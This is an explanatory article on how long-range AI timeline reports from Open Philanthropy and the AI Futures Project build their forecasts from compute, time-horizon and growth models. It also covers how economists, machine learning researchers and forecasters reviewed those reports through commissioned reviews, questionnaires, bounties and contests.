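# How researchers and forecasters have reviewed long-range AI timeline reports

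## The main timeline reports and how their models work

An AI timeline report gives probabilities for when AI will reach some very advanced level and explains the model behind them. The best-known examples date from 2020 to 2025. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson wrote several of them for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025 and a successor model that December. Nobody can score these forecasts until their dates arrive or are close. In the meantime, economists, machine learning researchers and experienced forecasters have reviewed the reports by checking their assumptions, arithmetic and, in some cases, code.

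Most of the reports concern the arrival of either transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, while AGI means a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. AI 2027 concerns a narrower event, the automation of programming inside an AI company.

Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, explained in *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* that the organisation had developed its picture of transformative AI to inform its own grants. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, said that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and that Cotra's report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

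Cotra said in an interview published by Filan (2021) as *Forecasting Transformative AI* that Open Philanthropy's decision depended most on whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Karnofsky had guessed in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% within 20 years, which is why these reports often refer to 2036. If the guess held, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk and could direct it at particular institutions and kinds of AI system. Cotra said that if she had found no plausible way for transformative AI to arrive in the next 30 years, the organisation would have cared more about slow investments, such as work with high school students, and talked a lot less about AI.

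Davidson's reports began in much the same way. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, credits Nick Beckstead with prompting the investigation, and on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he credits Karnofsky with prompting his report on economic growth. The AI Futures Project writes for a wider audience. It presents its model as a way to weigh many considerations openly, and has put it on a website where readers can change any input they disagree with.

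### How a compute-based model produces a date

Cotra's report and Davidson's later work use the same basic method. The modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that reaches the milestone, projects how much computation a developer will be able to afford in each future year, and finds the first year in which the developer can afford enough. An AI model learns through training, in which a computer compares the model's output with the right answer, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters), and repeats this an enormous number of times. Researchers measure the computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer.

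The approach builds on older forecasts. Cotra told Filan that forecasters in the tradition of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil estimated the processing power of the human brain and expected human-level AI once a computer that powerful cost $1,000 or $10,000. She thought this left out the larger expense of finding a program that would make such a computer useful. In current AI, finding that program means training it, and her report estimates what the training would cost.

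To do so she relies on anchors, known or measurable quantities that help in guessing what an unbuilt system will require. Her starting point is the computation a human brain performs, which she puts at about 10^15 FLOP per second. She then assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, mainly because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. From there, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates the training requirement with a formula:

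training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, centred on about 3 × 10^14, and K·P^α is the number of rounds of experience a model of that size needs. H is the length of each round, which Cotra calls the horizon length. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change improved the model's performance. This may be about one word for writing grammatical English, or years for abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations.

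Cotra considered any value of the horizon, H, from one second to several years plausible, and named it as her biggest source of uncertainty. The computation required is proportional to H, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more computation. Her median estimate of the requirement ranges from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon chosen. She combined these estimates with three other anchors drawn from biology, and the resulting distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

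The supply side has three parts:

C(t) = S(t) × h(t) × A(t)

S is the money a developer spends on its largest training run in year t, and h is the number of FLOP per dollar. Their product is the number of operations the computers actually carry out, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast with a similar structure, calls "physical FLOP". A is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less computation. If methods have become 100 times more efficient since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^28 with 2020 methods. That adjusted figure, C, is effective compute. Cotra instead lowers the compute requirement as methods improve, which gives the same date.

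*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's assumptions for 2025 onwards. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles about every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of GDP, after which it grows only as fast as the economy. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. The computation needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

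Together those rates multiply effective compute by ten every two and a half to three years. Suppose a dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP in 2025, so the billion-dollar run comes to 10^27 FLOP. A requirement of 10^31 is then four factors of ten away, and supply reaches it in the mid-2030s. A requirement of 10^38 is eleven factors of ten away, and the last of them take longer because spending has hit its ceiling by then. While the fast rates last, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about three years.

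Because the requirement is a probability distribution, the output is one too. The probability that a developer can afford the training run by year t equals the share of the requirement distribution that lies at or below C(t). Cotra used this as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She acknowledged that several specialised systems might together transform the economy before anyone could afford the single large model she had in mind, and that developers might have enough computation but lack the data or training environments. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky notes that Cotra expected the model to be too aggressive over the next few years and too conservative more than 50 years out. Forecasters therefore often publish both the model's raw output and an "all-things-considered" forecast, their view after adjusting that output by judgment.

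### The Open Philanthropy reports

Cotra released her report as a draft. She warned in her September 2020 announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the specific estimates were "very much in flux", and asked people not to share the key graphics on social media because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The estimates spread widely anyway. Grilo and Holm (2022) report in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* that Cotra gave transformative AI an 18% chance by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100, with a median of 2050. She thought anything from 2% to 45% could be defensible for 2036, and she could see herself settling anywhere from 60% to 90% for 2100. The medians she considered plausible ranged from about 2040 at the most aggressive to about 2090 at the most conservative.

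Sources give different medians for the same report, mostly because of rounding. Cotra's official figure is 2050. According to Hadshar, her best-guess model gives a probability of about 46% by 2050, so it reaches 50% slightly later. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary with diagrams, and the Astral Codex Ten essay both put that point at 2052. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in a comment on Grilo and Holm, read 2053 off Cotra's spreadsheet. Karnofsky reports about 2055, a figure Cotra has also given in an interview.

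Davidson's semi-informative priors report of March 2021 centres on a thought experiment rather than an estimate of required computation. Davidson considers what someone should believe about AGI's arrival if they had been cut off from the world since 1956, the year the field of AI began, and knew only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not yet arrived. The calculation starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. After N failures and no successes, the rule gives a chance of 1/(N + 2) that the next trial succeeds. Counting each year since 1956 as a failed trial gives N = 64, so the chance of AGI in the following year is 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%.

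Davidson rejects that answer because Laplace's rule also implies a 50% chance of researchers building AGI in their first year. He replaces the 50% with a first-year probability based on the history of other ambitious technologies. He favours a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central choice. After 64 years without success, the central value falls to about 1 in 364 a year, which gives a roughly 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

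The central estimate is higher if trials are counted in researcher-years or computation instead of calendar years. The number of researchers and the amount of computation have both been growing fast, so many more trials fall in the years before 2036, which raises the estimate to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. Davidson gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30%, kept the last 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then adjusted the weights to reflect the failure to build AGI so far. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%). He meant these as a starting point that other evidence could change.

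His other 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, examines something Cotra took for granted. Her definition of transformative AI involves economic growth about ten times faster than today's, and an economist might well doubt that such growth is possible. Davidson asks whether growth in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, could plausibly exceed 30% a year before 2100. He argues that growth sped up for much of history because more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. If AI can substitute for human workers, an economy can again turn its output into more workers, by building them, and growth can accelerate as before. The report gives a reason to take Cotra's milestone seriously but doesn't estimate when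 it will be reached.

In 2023 Davidson returned to forecasting dates with a compute-centric model of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative. He took the training requirement from Cotra's method but, unlike her, modeled how AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of it. The model divides hardware and software research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of them, from 20% at the start of the period to 100% at the end, which adds to the research effort and speeds up further progress. The model also assumes that each improvement takes more research effort than the one before, which slows progress. Economists call this assumption semi-endogenous growth. With Davidson's own settings, the model put AGI in 2040.

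### Time horizons, AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

By 2025 forecasters could draw on measurements of how AI systems perform on tasks that take people hours, which had barely existed in 2020. The most influential come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It gives the same tasks to an AI model, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the human working time, and finds the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. That time is the model's 50% time horizon. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, it succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter. These time horizons are unrelated to Cotra's horizon length, despite the similar name.

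Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and METR has extended the trend into the future as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The AI 2027 forecast builds on this extrapolation. AI 2027 is a narrative about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. Its dates come from a timelines appendix, which forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. To qualify, an AI must match what a company's entire coding staff would produce if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies.

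The appendix has two versions of the model. One extends the time horizon trend until it reaches a length that the authors associate with a superhuman coder. It allows for AI that speeds up its own development and for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The other version estimates when AI will master a set of research engineering tasks, then adds time to close the remaining gaps between that and a superhuman coder. With median inputs, the medians fell in 2027 and 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a model median of December 2028, but his all-things-considered median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not yet found.

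The AI Futures Model of December 2025 combines time horizons with effective compute. It drops the comparison with the brain and treats the trend on METR's tasks as better evidence of how much effective compute advanced AI will need. It projects how the time horizon lengthens as effective compute grows, and sets a horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers. In the model, software progress depends on human labour, AI labour and computation for experiments, so a shortage of computation limits how far faster coding can speed up research. After coding is automated, the model continues to the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and then to AI that surpasses people at almost everything.

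The headline milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder to the automated coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. This is a somewhat weaker requirement. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, citing unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th of 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, got 2029 from the model with his inputs and made 2030 his own forecast. These dates are from publication and don't reflect any revisions in 2026.

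### Different milestones, different dates

The forecasts refer to quite different events, but lining them up by year alone makes it seem that one community has steadily moved its estimate earlier.

| Report | Event forecast | Headline forecast at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI able to raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year if used wherever profitable | Median 2050 |
| Davidson, semi-informative priors, 2021 | AGI that costs no more than human labour | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
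| Davidson, explosive growth, 2021 | World economic growth above 30% a year | No date; plausibility before 2100 |
| Davidson, compute-centric model, 2023 | AGI | 2040 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 (model) |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) |

Cotra defines her milestone by AI's potential effect on economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years; at 20% annual growth, it would double in just under four. Her definition concerns what the AI could do if people used it wherever it was profitable, so laws or slow adoption could hold actual growth well below 20% after the milestone has passed. The AI doesn't have to be an AGI. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person overall, with gaps in some areas and superhuman ability in others. Davidson's AGI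 must be able to do virtually every cognitive task within a cost limit, but his definition doesn't require any particular effect on growth. An automated coder could exist while AI was still bad at most other jobs.

The same forecasters can give probabilities that differ more than threefold depending on how the milestone is defined. Hadshar reports a survey of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, taken at the end of a 2022 tournament on existential risk. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI, defined there as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, by the same date.

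Forecasters also can't convert a date for one milestone into a date for another by adding a fixed number of years. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) in less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three, leaving 40% for a longer gap. A forecaster could accept his date for the automated coder and still expect Cotra's economic transformation in the 2040s.

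## How outside reviews are commissioned and published

Open Philanthropy looked for critics of its ideas about AI timelines before it had written any of the reports. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky recalls that he and his colleagues began by discussing the main arguments with AI researchers, economists and others. These conversations were of limited use because the staff couldn't state the arguments precisely enough to give anyone a fair chance of refuting them. So Open Philanthropy wrote the arguments up as technical reports, commissioned reviews from outside experts, and published most of the reviews.

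### Choosing reviewers

Karnofsky thought no job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive. He was also wary of relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to asking solar energy companies to forecast climate change. Open Philanthropy instead chose reviewers who knew the subject each report drew on most. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's biological anchors report, economists reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty reviewed his report on semi-informative priors. Grilo and Holm compiled the reviewers' names in June 2022, along with the posts they held at the time.

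| Report | Authors of published reviews |
|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Roger Grosse (computer science, University of Toronto); Julian Michael (PhD student in computer science, University of Washington); Sam Bowman (visiting researcher, Anthropic); Rohin Shah (AGI safety, DeepMind); Jennifer Lin (Future of Humanity Institute); Marius Hobbhahn (independent AI safety research); one anonymous reviewer |
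| Semi-informative priors | Alan Hájek (philosophy, Australian National University); Jeremy Strasser (PhD student in philosophy, same university); Joseph Halpern (computer science, Cornell); Robin Hanson (economics, George Mason University) |
| Explosive growth | Benjamin Jones (entrepreneurship and strategy, Northwestern); Dietrich Vollrath (economics, University of Houston); Paul Gaggl (economics, University of North Carolina at Charlotte); Jakub Growiec (SGH Warsaw School of Economics); Anton Korinek (economics of AI, Centre for the Governance of AI); Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (Global Priorities Institute); Ben Garfinkel (Future of Humanity Institute) |

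None of the named reviewers of Cotra's report was working as a neuroscientist or a biologist, although her anchors come from the brain and from evolution. Open Philanthropy had consulted neuroscientists separately for an earlier report by Joe Carlsmith on the brain's computing power, but that report didn't cover everything Cotra took from biology.

The public lists of reviewers also omit some people who checked the work. In the acknowledgements of *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) thanks David Roodman, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman for reviewing drafts in depth, though neither is among the published reviewers. Davidson also thanks Harry Mallinson for reviewing the code, which even a close reader of a report can easily leave unchecked.

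A funder that picks its own reviewers will mostly hear from people willing to take the question seriously. Karnofsky acknowledged that the experts with the most damaging counterarguments might find the idea too silly to engage with, and he hoped wider publicity would prompt them to respond.

### The questionnaire sent to Joseph Halpern

Open Philanthropy asked Halpern to review a draft of the semi-informative priors report. It gave him a list of general questions, followed by a set of specific claims to accept or dispute.

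The general questions began with a request for Halpern to summarise the report's claims and arguments. The summary lets an author check whether a reviewer who later disagrees has understood the model. Halpern described the model accurately. He found the central question clear and called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, although he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions.

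Open Philanthropy then asked Halpern whether he would have chosen a different estimate. The draft gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 17%, slightly lower than the published figures. Halpern answered that 7% was as reasonable as any other figure if the goal was a single number, but he had doubts about aiming for a single number.

When asked what the report had missed, Halpern couldn't name an obvious omission, but he expected there were some. He argued that ten smart people would think of more factors than one author had, and he offered a few. A government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. If AGI required several breakthroughs in sequence, the model's parameters would need recalculating after each one. He thought Davidson knew about this last problem but gave it too little attention.

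Halpern raised his main objection when asked what Open Philanthropy should fix before publication. He wasn't comfortable with using a single probability for something so uncertain, because it hides how confident the forecaster is in it. In reply to a final general question about presentation, he raised smaller points, citing related research on the likelihood of breakthroughs and querying some of the wording. One passage assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow at a constant exponential rate, which would eventually produce more AI researchers than people. Davidson reworded it, along with another passage that Halpern had found unclear.

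The second part of the questionnaire set out four of the report's modelling choices, phrased to bring out any disagreement:

- The inputs that matter most are the chance of success in the first trial, the definition of a trial, the starting date (if it is late) and the forecasts of future effort. A table showed the chance of AGI by 2036 moving between 1.5% and 28% as these varied.
- Some other inputs, such as a very early starting date, matter much less.
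- The calculation uses one particular family of probability distributions.
- The final estimate averages several versions of the model, with weights that change as years pass without AGI.

Halpern replied to the question about the choice of distribution that Davidson was asking the wrong question and should have used a set of weighted distributions. He gave a similar answer about the averaging. The specific questions were useful for learning whether he would have set a parameter differently, but he disagreed with the approach itself and had already explained why in his answers to the open questions. A shorter form with questions only about the four modelling choices would have made that objection harder to express.

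Open Philanthropy printed Davidson's reply below the answers. He accepted that the report probably left out unknown considerations and said readers should treat it as one perspective on when AGI will arrive. He didn't change the method, explaining that he had wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis and that comparing ways of making decisions would also have meant modelling the available actions and their payoffs. The questionnaire asked reviewers for advice and left the decision to publish with Open Philanthropy, so Halpern's objection appeared alongside the report without delaying it.

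### Replies and publication

Other reviewers wrote more freely, including one who spent about seven hours on the explosive growth report and sent an email with their own calculation. The reviewer estimated that the world would need about 46 years of 30% growth, or 600 to 800 years of 2% growth, for everyone to consume as much as Bill Gates could, which the reviewer took to be $4 billion a year. The reviewer suspected that growth would slow once people had little left to want. Davidson answered that better technology might keep improving what people consume without using more resources, and the reviewer agreed that growth could continue for many reasons. Open Philanthropy published all three messages, so readers can see how much the two still disagreed.

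The correspondence with Benjamin Jones examined the report's argument more closely. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Jones praised the report's clarity and balance but considered 30% annual growth very unlikely. He declined to give a probability, which the free format allowed. Davidson had argued that annual growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, had some precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends almost entirely on a poorly known starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth look possible. He considered it better established that growth rose by about three percentage points.

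Davidson conceded that this made him less inclined to rely on the argument, but he didn't drop it. He replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss 3% growth and would have been wrong. To prevent arbitrarily low starting points, he also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted while the world economy doubled several times in a row. His concession weakened one of the report's supporting arguments but did not change its conclusion.

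Jones and Davidson disagreed more deeply about bottlenecks. Jones argued that the parts of an economy that improve fastest become cheap and shrink as a share of output, so the slow parts come to determine overall growth. Farming, for example, fell from about half of US output to a couple of percent despite enormous gains in productivity. Davidson replied that AI could raise output a great deal before such limits took hold, for instance by supplying expert medical advice, teaching and legal work in almost unlimited quantities. Neither persuaded the other, and the review doesn't settle who was right. Settling it would require investigating how much of the economy AI could improve before the remaining tasks held back growth.

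Reviewers usually saw the reports months before the public did. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* is dated 9 December 2020, and Davidson published the report on 25 March 2021. Roodman reviewed Cotra's draft in April 2020, five months before she released the draft, but Open Philanthropy added his review to the public folder only later. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* brought the review to a wider audience on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several commenters disputed his criticism that Cotra had averaged frameworks that contradict one another. They answered that she meant the frameworks as rival hypotheses, which needn't agree. Publishing the review allowed readers to correct it, but too late to help anyone who had already used it privately.

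Three of the reports Karnofsky relied on have no published reviews. For Carlsmith's report on the brain, Open Philanthropy released notes from conversations with experts instead, because it hadn't yet designed its review process with publication in mind. Grilo and Holm found 23 of them, covering neuroscience, physics, computer science and several branches of medicine. Roodman's *Human Trajectory*, which extrapolates long-run world economic growth, had no review of its own, but Karnofsky noted that much of its analysis reappears in Davidson's explosive growth report, which was reviewed. The third, a history of past AI forecasts, was not reviewed, and Karnofsky gave no reason.

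### Carlsmith's report and its table of probabilities

Open Philanthropy used a more structured format for a later report by Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith divides his argument into premises and gives each a probability. Reviewers supplied their own probabilities and objections, and Carlsmith replied in blue within their comments. He then published a table of every reviewer's numbers and main objections.

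The public collection has twelve reviews, two of them anonymous. Carlsmith approached some reviewers because he expected them to disagree with him, in either direction, and others because he wanted reactions from thoughtful people with different backgrounds. A few more came through a general invitation to the Global Priorities Institute. When a reader asked why so few reviewers were mainstream machine learning researchers, he answered that learning how they would react hadn't been a priority.

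This field is small, so the same people repeatedly write and review its reports. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel reviewed both this report and Davidson's on explosive growth. Kokotajlo and Lifland also reviewed this report and later wrote AI 2027. Twelve reviews are therefore less independent than they would be in a field with thousands of researchers.

The table makes it easy to see where reviewers disagree. Two reviewers may reach very different totals because they differ over one premise, which would be hard to find by reading twelve separate essays. But the table works best for people who accept the premises as a sensible way to divide up the question. Someone with Halpern's kind of objection can enter numbers, but the objection won't show up in them. Carlsmith's written exchanges make up for some of this, and a similar survey later completed by 21 superforecasters included an extra question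 about whether splitting the argument into stages was misleading.

An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format, so the collection omits it. Readers know it exists only because Carlsmith mentioned it, and they can't tell whether it would have changed the overall picture.

### Drafts of AI 2027 and the error bounty

The AI 2027 team sought comments on a much larger scale, circulating drafts as shared online documents. One person who followed the work recalled comments from dozens of people, possibly hundreds, over dozens of revisions. Much of the discussion was about technical disagreements. Judged only by the number of readers, this review looks more thorough than any of Open Philanthropy's.

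But those readers were mainly reviewing the scenario. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic called titotal published a detailed attack on the timelines model, arguing among other things that changing its starting time horizon barely changed its dates. Another reader then asked whether anyone had noticed such problems in the drafts. The authors replied that nobody had raised titotal's criticisms. They had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but thought almost none of them had looked at it.

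The team asked a few people to review the timelines forecast specifically, most notably forecasters from FutureSearch. It mainly asked them for their own estimates of the model's parameters. Some also formed opinions about the model's structure, but the team hadn't specifically requested feedback on that. A forecaster can carefully estimate every parameter without discovering that one of them hardly affects the forecast date, because finding that out requires changing the parameter and seeing whether the date moves.

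This answer relies on the authors' memory, and nobody seems to have checked it against the comments on every draft. Still, it fits with how they divided their time. They estimated that they had put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario, which they considered the more valuable part of the project. The model had received less review than any other part of AI 2027, and it drew some of the heaviest criticism because many outside readers cared more about the dates.

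After publication, the AI Futures Project offered a bounty to people who found errors. A bounty can attract people the authors would not have thought to ask, and it rewards the tedious checking that invited readers tend to skip. It suits mistakes that both sides can confirm, such as a wrong figure or a line of code that doesn't match the description. It works less well for complaints that an assumption is unreasonable, because the authors may sincerely disagree.

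### Open contests for criticism

Contests also let critics volunteer, but reward arguments as well as corrections. Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists first prizes of $50,000, second prizes of $37,500 and third prizes of $25,000. These prizes were large enough to justify weeks of work on an essay, including by people with no connection to the organisation.

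The judges wanted the strongest challenges to their own views, and the winning entries were, on the whole, more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were. Schukraft cautioned readers against concluding that the entries had collectively changed the judges' views very much, and the organisers acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners. A prize shows that the judges found a criticism worth reading but, unlike Davidson's replies to his reviewers, doesn't show which points they accepted or why they rejected the rest.

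An earlier competition, the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, gave a prize to Jennifer Lin's review of the biological anchors report. Open Philanthropy had already commissioned and published the review, but the contest brought it a larger audience. Lin questioned whether researchers know how to define a range of possible AI designs that contains a workable one and that they could search efficiently. One admirer had asked whether anyone had ever shared the review as a separate post, since many people might learn from it.

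Reviews written for small contests can still find important omissions. Grilo and Holm wrote their critique of Karnofsky's timelines for a Red Team Challenge run by Training for Good. They looked up the credentials of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, but didn't analyse the reviews themselves, and noticed that Karnofsky hadn't accounted for the history of past forecasts. He responded by adding the note that it was unreviewed. A little over three hours after they posted the critique, Wildeford pointed out that they had swapped Cotra's most aggressive and most conservative medians.

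## Checking the anchors taken from brains and evolution

Most of the argument over Cotra's report has been about one input, the amount of computation needed to train a transformative model. Because nobody has built such a model, Cotra estimated the amount in six ways from facts about brains, genes and evolution. Reviewers have disputed whether those facts have any bearing on engineered AI, and how much the choice among them changes the forecast date.

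### The six anchors and their weights

All six estimates assume the methods of 2020, or methods researchers could have developed from them within a few years. Each estimate is a wide probability distribution, and the table gives its median.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
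| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model; each round of experience lasts 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized running cost, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Each round lasts 17 minutes to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each round lasts about 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
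| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is higher still | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. That is only ten times what the AI company DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought an AI would need much more, because current models learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. She therefore multiplied the estimate by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. She then reduced the probability of the lowest values, reasoning that if so little computation were enough, some company would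 already have paid for it and profited enormously. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP per second. She assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time, which gives 10^25 FLOP per second, or about 10^41 FLOP over the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared. She believed engineers could improve on evolution, for instance by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability, but she didn't lower the median to reflect this. She called this an "easy fudge" to make up for things she hadn't counted, such as whatever came before true neurons. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

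The three neural network anchors together carry 65% of the weight. All three use the training formula given earlier and the same model size, and differ only in horizon length. Cotra argued that a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training a model to have it might take rounds of experience that last equally long.

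She also gave reasons to expect shorter rounds. People can reward good behaviour long before its results are in, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Skills learned over short periods may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around twenty. The overall horizon depends heavily on how well skills carry over. In one simple calculation, Cotra spread the training data over horizons from one second to 32 years, giving a fixed share to the shortest, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The overall horizon came to 4.4 years with a share of 20% and 15 minutes with a share of 80%.

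The genome anchor also assumes a horizon of years, but replaces the neural network anchors' 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might manage something similar. Cotra doubted that they could do it soon, and she had some evidence. Mice have about as much DNA as people. If the size of the genome determined the cost, then training a mouse-sized model to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does would have cost about $2 million in 2020, and somebody would probably have done it. With the usual number of parameters, she put the cost at $200 million, which would explain why nobody had. (Her printed formula for the $200 million contains a slip. It has 10^11 in the place of the parameter count, which would make the cost about $4 billion. The total she reports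 follows from the 3 × 10^9 parameters she gives in the text.)

Cotra combined the anchors by taking a weighted average of the probability, under each one, that a given amount of computation is enough. In her model, transformative AI does not arrive before 2100 if all the anchors are too low. The weights are her own judgments of how plausible each anchor is, and summaries sometimes misreport them. Epoch AI's summary lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long horizon, the reverse of Cotra's figures.

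### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejects the use of biological anchors to forecast AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his case as a series of dialogues with other forecasters, including one called OpenPhil whose lines he wrote himself. The dialogues begin in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow. Moravec had correctly extrapolated the supply of computing power, but he didn't know how fast researchers would learn to build minds, or how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge.

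Yudkowsky argues that a biological quantity can't fill this gap. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. That forecast is obviously absurd because people know roughly how brains and chips use energy, and how different the processes are. Yudkowsky says that brains and AI systems will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how each uses it.

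Yudkowsky also expects estimates based on biology to overstate the computation needed for AGI. He recalls that in about 2006 someone estimated that evolution had performed around 10^43 operations and concluded that AGI was a long way off. He dismissed the figure at the time, reasoning that repeating evolution appealed mainly to people who had no idea how to design a mind, and that researchers were bound to find a method that needed less computation. He couldn't then have named gradient descent, which now trains neural networks through a long series of small corrections. He applies the same reasoning to Cotra's brain-sized models, arguing that if AGI arrives in 2040, its makers will have used a method nobody knew about in 2021.

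Cotra's model allows for better methods by reducing the computation required every year. Yudkowsky replies that a steady reduction can't represent a new kind of method. If it could, a team using only the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match professional Go players with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. But in 2006 deep neural networks barely worked, and extra computing power would not have fixed them. This is a good argument against treating progress as smooth, but it doesn't help predict when the next such method will arrive, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know.

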